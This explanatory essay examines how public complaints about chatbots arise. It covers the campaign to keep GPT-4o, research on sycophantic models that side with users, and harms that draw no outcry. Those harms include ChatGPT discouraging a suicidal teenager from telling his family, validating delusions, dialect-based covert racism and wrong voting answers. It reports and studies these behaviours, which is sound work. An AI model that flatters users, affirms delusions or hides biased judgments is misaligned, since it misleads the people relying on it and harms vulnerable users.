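Many campaigners said that newer models were cold or had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted messages from people in distress or seeking companionship. The test ran 14 scenarios of ten messages each five times per model, producing 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

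The average empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Safety scores differed more. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 to 8.41) but lower at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 to 9.70). In one scenario where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the danger fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

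Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users had misdiagnosed the change. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 users were complaining about, and did so through the programming interface. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently there than in ChatGPT's chat window. The judge was also a product of the company Michael Keeman founded, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians.

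The study's empathy scores also measure only part of what people missed about GPT-4o. A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings well enough to score 9 for empathy and still lack the humor or familiar manner that the person enjoyed. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The results are better evidence about safety, and suggest that a user could find GPT-4o more caring even though it was less likely to detect that the user was in danger.

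### How a few accounts can sound like a crowd

Ten accounts wrote 28.1 percent of the posts in Lai's study. One account posted 79 times in nine days, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Attachment appeared in 27 percent of the posts, but this therefore doesn't mean that 27 percent of the campaigners felt it, let alone 27 percent of ChatGPT's users.

Even among devoted users, most never started a post under the hashtag. The share was about 94 percent if Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate of 100,000 daily users is right and each account in Wu's study belonged to a different one of them.

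Political discussion is similarly lopsided. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory*, cite a finding that about 10 percent of Twitter users produced 97 percent of the political tweets. They argue that people who see mostly the loudest users come to think extreme opinions are more common than they are.

Other users' reactions can also teach people to sound angrier. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. It is less certain whether outrage also makes tweets spread further. Brady and other colleagues estimated in 2017 that each moral-emotional word in a tweet increased sharing by about 20 percent. Burton, Cruz and Hahn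 (2021) then showed that this model predicted sharing no better than an absurd one based on the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Van Bavel later pooled 27 studies and estimated the increase at about 13 percent.

None of this research was about chatbots. Most of the posts Lai studied had little reach, with a median of 13 likes and 440 views. Some of the campaign's influence probably came from addressing Altman, as 39 percent of the replies did.

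*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* measures opinion about AI models using 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. Among posts that named a single model or company, 38 percent were negative, 20 percent positive and the rest neutral. Dissatisfied users are more likely to post, so these figures don't show that they outnumber satisfied users.

Changes over time are more informative than the totals, because a forum's usual bias toward complaint affects posts both before and after a release. Around the release of GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points. A separate study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*, used a different method and found that the negative share of posts on ChatGPT forums rose from 20 to 33 percent after the same release. The negative share on Reddit can also fall, as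 it did for posts about Anthropic's models, from 49 to 27 percent between late 2023 and late 2025.

Still, these comparisons can't show how typical users felt. A controversial release may bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have posted, and Reddit's users are more technically engaged than most people.

### The groups that companies call "the public"

When a company says that it has listened to the public, it may have heard from groups with different interests and very unequal power:

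| Group | Power over a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent posters | They can embarrass the company and organize cancellations | GPT-4o's return in August 2025 |
| Silent users | They can leave or change how they use the product, but mostly only the company can see this | The 0.1 percent who still chose GPT-4o |
| Journalists | They can reach people who never use the product and get answers from executives | The front-page story about Bing Chat |
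| Investors and owners | They can withhold money, replace managers or, if they control the company, give orders | Musk's influence on Grok |
| Officials | They can demand records, impose fines, sue or refuse to buy | The 42-state subpoena to OpenAI |
| Competitors | They can win over dissatisfied customers | Altman's "code red" over Google |
| Harmed people who are not users | They have no subscription to cancel and usually need a court, an official or a journalist to help them | Women whose photographs Grok undressed |

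One person can belong to several groups. When Musk attacked Gemini, he was a frequent poster on X and owned both X and a competing chatbot.

Large customers can get concessions without any public protest. OpenAI gave business and education customers seven more weeks with GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It also lets large organizations and schools turn on some older models while they adapt to new ones (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Developers have even longer, because GPT-4o stays in the programming interface until January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Businesses have practical reasons to need more time, since replacing a model can break their software, but individual users got two weeks even though some had also built their work around GPT-4o.

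OpenAI also decided which evidence of public opinion to act on. In August it responded to the protests, although the people posting were a small and unusual group. In January it cited usage figures that included millions of people who couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. Either kind of evidence can be reasonable, but a company that chooses between them after seeing the results can usually find public support for its own view.

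### When a small group is right

The number of people who make a factual complaint doesn't affect whether it is true. The user in India who reported a hostile Microsoft chatbot in November 2022 was nearly alone in complaining, and later events supported the complaint. One person can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is.

The number of people on each side matters more when they are asking a company to serve their tastes. But even then, a majority had little reason to object to keeping GPT-4o as an option, because no one else had to use it. The best arguments for retiring it were the cost of running it and the danger to the people who chose it.

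Those people also had the most at stake. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that losing one they relied on could feel like losing a friend. In the study that Boles describes, about 15 percent of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, though the researchers relied on what people wrote and didn't diagnose anyone. Someone who might be seriously hurt by the change has good reason to post about it, even 79 times, and people who barely noticed it have no reason to post.

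But caring strongly about a model doesn't show that it is good for you. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a companion she created with ChatGPT. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. She would probably suffer if OpenAI suddenly took the companion away, but spending 15 hours a day with it is also a reason to worry about its effect on her.

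The families suing OpenAI also had a great deal at stake, and they wanted nearly the opposite of what the campaigners wanted, so strength of feeling can't settle the dispute. But it is a good reason to find out what is happening to both groups, and to withdraw a model gradually even if withdrawing it is right.

Such people are also easy to dismiss unfairly. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". In about 13 percent of the posts with a demand in Wu's study, people objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, delusional or fake.

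### What a survey of affected users would have to ask

A survey could test whether the campaigners spoke for other users, but an ordinary representative sample would include too few GPT-4o users. OpenAI consulted roughly 1,000 people on its guidelines in 2025. If 0.1 percent of users choose GPT-4o each day, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about one of them.

OpenAI would have to use its records to draw separate random samples of people who chose GPT-4o daily, people who chose it occasionally, and people who used it only while it was the default. It should include people who have since left ChatGPT, because they may have left because of GPT-4o's removal. Outside researchers should write the questions and publish the results, since OpenAI has a stake in them.

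*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) shows that researchers can ask such people directly. It combined 13 interviews and 43 survey responses with more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, and found that model updates can disrupt people's relationships with their AI companions. But its 43 survey responses are far too few to compare these groups.

The survey would need to ask about at least five things:

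- **Use.** What did people use GPT-4o for, how many hours a day did they spend with it, and did anyone else provide the same help?
- **Loss.** What could they no longer do after the change, and how did it affect their work, sleep and mood?
- **Harm.** Had GPT-4o ever encouraged them to do something they regretted, or led them to withdraw from other people?
- **Remedy.** Would longer notice, a warmer setting on a newer model or a higher price for the old one have been acceptable?
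- **Protest.** Had they posted, signed a petition or canceled a subscription because of the change?

Researchers need the last question to compare protesters with people who stayed silent. If both groups lost about the same amount, the protesters were speaking for many others. If the losses fell mostly on the protesters, the campaign represented a small group, which could still have a strong claim to help.

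Participants should also compare GPT-4o with a newer model without knowing which is which. They should compare whole conversations, because a model's manner may be hard to recognize from one reply. Someone who can't tell the models apart may miss the familiar name, or may object mainly to having had no choice.

The researchers should then ask the same people again several months later. The posts Lai studied came from the first nine days, when people were most upset. Some of those people may since have grown to like a newer model or found other support, while others may be doing worse and have stopped posting.

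Even a good survey would miss some of the harm. People in a crisis may not recognize that a chatbot is making it worse, so researchers would also need to ask participants' relatives, with their permission, and read some of the conversations. The survey also couldn't reach users who had died, and their families could describe only what they had seen.

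## Which misconduct provokes no outcry?

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o could say publicly what they had lost, but many people whom a chatbot treats badly never complain in public. Misconduct provokes an outcry only if people encounter it, recognize it as a fault, object to it, and show it to others. If any of these steps fails, the company may hear nothing, however serious the harm. For example, AI agents that work out of public view can misbehave without any member of the public encountering the misconduct.

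### How many complaints a fault produces

Multiplying the number of users by a rate for each step gives a rough estimate of the number of public complaints. Each rate applies only to the people left after the previous step. The table shows this calculation for two faults in a chatbot with 500 million users, ChatGPT's weekly total in spring 2025. All the rates are illustrative except the 0.07 percent.

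| Step | Flattery | People left | Validation of delusions | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the conduct | 50% | 250,000,000 | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Recognize it as a fault | 20% | 50,000,000 | 2% | 7,000 |
| Object to it | 50% | 25,000,000 | 50% | 3,500 |
| Post about it | 0.1% | 25,000 | 0.1% | About 4 |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't measure how many users were harmed or how many had delusions that ChatGPT encouraged. It is probably too high as an estimate of the second group, because ChatGPT will have answered some of these people well, though it may also miss people with a single delusion and no other symptoms.

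Rare conditions are also hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 3 users in 10,000 were in such a state, and a detection system found all 3 but wrongly flagged 4 others, the measured rate would be 0.07 percent instead of 0.03, and most of the people flagged would be well.

Flattery draws 25,000 posts and encouraged delusions draw four, mostly because far fewer people encounter the second fault. That accounts for a factor of about 700, while the lower chance of recognizing it accounts for a factor of 10. If people recognized encouraged delusions as easily as flattery, there would still be only 35 posts about them. The calculation doesn't include how much damage a fault does, so complaints about an annoying habit can easily outnumber complaints about a deadly one.

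The estimate gives every post equal weight, although one article by a well-known columnist can have more effect than thousands of posts by strangers. It also leaves out relatives and friends, who may notice what the user doesn't.

### Conduct that people like

The chatbot flattery of April 2025 was so excessive that it was funny. A chatbot that quietly takes the user's side in a quarrel is more likely to please people, and many ask for advice about quarrels. Almost a third of US teenagers say they use AI instead of other people for "serious conversations", according to Stanford (2026).

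*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often models take the user's side. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

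The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. The supportive replies came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, so OpenAI's model was already producing such replies five months before the update that drew protests. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

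A single exchange changed people's judgment. Those the AI supported felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62, 43 and 25 percent in the three experiments, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which most resemble ordinary use, but even there the difference in how right people felt was a full point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those the AI had contradicted apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had supported.

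The participants preferred the AI that had this effect on them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to come back to it. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". Somebody who believes that a chatbot has weighed both sides and found in their favor has no reason to complain. The other person in the quarrel might, but never sees the conversation.

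These experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery itself, because they had no neutral AI for comparison. In the live experiment, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people reacting to being scolded. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

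In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and found smaller effects. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or used none. At the end, people assigned the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people assigned the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did.

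A drop of 0.19 points over three weeks is too small for anyone to notice, let alone trace to a chatbot. The pleasure of talking to a sycophantic chatbot is much easier to notice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

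Users may even object when a chatbot behaves better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user almost no matter what. In automated tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most agreeable version 8.7 percent. But when nearly 400 people used the model to discuss policy questions or improve their emails, they found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

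The participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehood, since they were discussing matters of opinion and email drafts and had little chance to catch the errors that the automated tests revealed. The same is true of much ordinary use. A company that judged these four versions by users' complaints would have reason to withdraw the most accurate one. But more flattery didn't raise ratings above the ordinary model's, so users may dislike contradiction more than they want praise.

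Some users do notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who decided that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Some lost their motivation after realizing that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and reported benefits to their mental health, so even users who recognize the flattery disagree about whether it is a fault.

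### Harm inside private conversations

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. He died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that set off the protest about flattery. The public learned about his conversations in August, when his parents sued the company.

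The reporters found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The reporters probably missed other cases, but some of the people they found might have become ill even without ChatGPT.

In such cases, several of the steps toward an outcry don't happen. A person with a delusion doesn't recognize it as one, and may be delighted with a chatbot that shares it. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, so the company did see the emails as a sign of something odd, but anyone sorting them into praise and complaints would have counted them as praise.

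People who do recognize the harm may be unable or unwilling to make it public. Few want to publish a conversation about suicide under their own name, and those who died cannot do so. OpenAI could have looked for such conversations itself, but at the time its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of distress.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people out of 500 million. Many of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, and the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. Outsiders can't tell either because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out, they have only individual cases and a few company reports that they must take at face value.

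These cases reached the courts instead, where one family can start a case with a record of what the chatbot wrote. In November 2025, Fortune reported seven more suits in California, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no history of mental illness. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, in what its attorney general called the first lawsuit by a state against the company, according to PBS.

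The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't, rather than the flattery itself. On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. A single California proceeding now covers many of the private cases.

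According to Levy, OpenAI replied that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average is a poor measure of use by the people in these lawsuits. If 99 percent of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1 percent spent five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes. The states are worried about the 1 percent. The average hides their heavy use, just as the percentage of thumbs-up ratings hid Bing Chat's angriest conversations.

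KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes relatives in a San Francisco courtroom who did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. But filing suit has already made conversations public that no user had posted. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### Mistakes that look like correct answers

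In an October 2026 test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to questions about voting logistics 14 percent of the time, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so a test seems to have led to a fix without users having to protest first.

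Users are badly placed to start such a protest. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline usually doesn't know it, so they can't tell if the answer is wrong. Gemini's false pictures spread quickly because nearly everyone who saw them already knew what the Founding Fathers looked like. Most people who could spot a mistake about voting rules have no need to ask a chatbot about them. A voter who turns up too late may blame the election office or their own memory, and by then a correction can't help them.

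An answer can also mislead without containing any mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Someone who sees 2, 4 and 6 might guess "even numbers that go up by two" and ask a chatbot for another example. If the chatbot gives 8, 10 and 12, the example is correct and fits the guess, so the person becomes surer of a rule that is too narrow. An example such as 14, 2 and 30 would have revealed the error.

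In the experiment, 29.5 percent of people who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it, nearly five times the rate among people who used a GPT model with its ordinary behavior. The number puzzle is artificial, but someone researching a medical symptom or a suspicion about a neighbor could go wrong in the same way and would have no false statement to screenshot.

### Patterns that no single answer reveals

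Even an expert can't see some faults in a single conversation, because each answer is defensible by itself. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes one such fault. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. Many of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, with "I be so happy" in one and "I am so happy" in the other. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models to describe the writer, suggest a job for them, or judge them in an imaginary criminal case.

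The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. When the only evidence was the defendant's words, they convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent of speakers of standard English.

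A defendant would see only one verdict, and the models convicted most speakers of standard English too. A tester would need about 800 independent verdicts for each dialect to detect a gap of 6.6 percentage points reliably by the usual statistical standards. Users could pool their results, as in the salary example, but they would first have to suspect that their grammar mattered and then write the same request convincingly in a dialect they might not speak.

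When Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people by name, the newer models mostly produced favorable words. Those answers alone would have been falsely reassuring, because training on human ratings had reduced open prejudice but left prejudice about dialect largely intact. This fits the argument that penalties can select for concealed faults.

The study is more than two years old, its newest model was GPT-4, and no court was deciding cases this way. Later research suggests the problem extends beyond these models and this dialect. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig et al., 2024) tested ten varieties of English and found that ChatGPT's replies to less favored ones were more condescending and relied more on stereotypes. Native speakers rated those replies, so people can notice some of this in a single answer, especially the condescension. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers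 of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found similar prejudice. The models it tested were also biased when the prompt openly labeled someone as a dialect speaker, perhaps because fewer people have objected to that prejudice.

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. It gave lower-quality answers to questions in several minority dialects of English, and typing errors made the difference worse. The audit requires only the access a customer has, so users could in principle run it themselves. But a shopper who gets a poor answer is more likely to rephrase the question than to test Rufus for dialect bias.

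### How hidden conduct becomes public

Journalists, leaks and lawsuits can expose conduct that users never protested. In August 2025, Horwitz reported in the Reuters article *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator announced an investigation the day after the article appeared.

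Users could hardly have exposed this on their own. A child might enjoy such a conversation or be too embarrassed to mention it, and parents rarely see it. Even a parent who found one could have mistaken it for a malfunction. The leaked document showed that Meta had decided to permit such conversations, which screenshots alone could not have shown.

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with test accounts presented as minors. Meta called the tests "manufactured" but added some restrictions. It still took nearly four more months for the press to reveal the guidelines and for Meta to remove the passages about children. The guidelines were older than the leak, so children may have been exposed to such conversations for longer.

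Lawsuits have been much slower than the protest about flattery, which worked within days. Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death, Florida sued after 14 months, and the other eight states sued after 18. People kept using the product in the meantime. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit can't have prompted that change, though it may have influenced later safeguards.

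Publicity can speed up further reports, because a user or worried relative who reads about one case may recognize another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes how reports of harm from long personal conversations with chatbots, at first infrequent, increased sharply in the summer of 2025. In the estimate above, raising the share of people who recognize encouraged delusions from 2 to 20 percent increases the number of posts from about four to 35, and each post can alert more people.

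Reporters and lawyers are most likely to pursue a death, a harmed child or a shocking document. A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot, or a shopper who gets worse answers because of their dialect, has a much weaker story and little to sue over. Such faults usually stay hidden until somebody tests for them.
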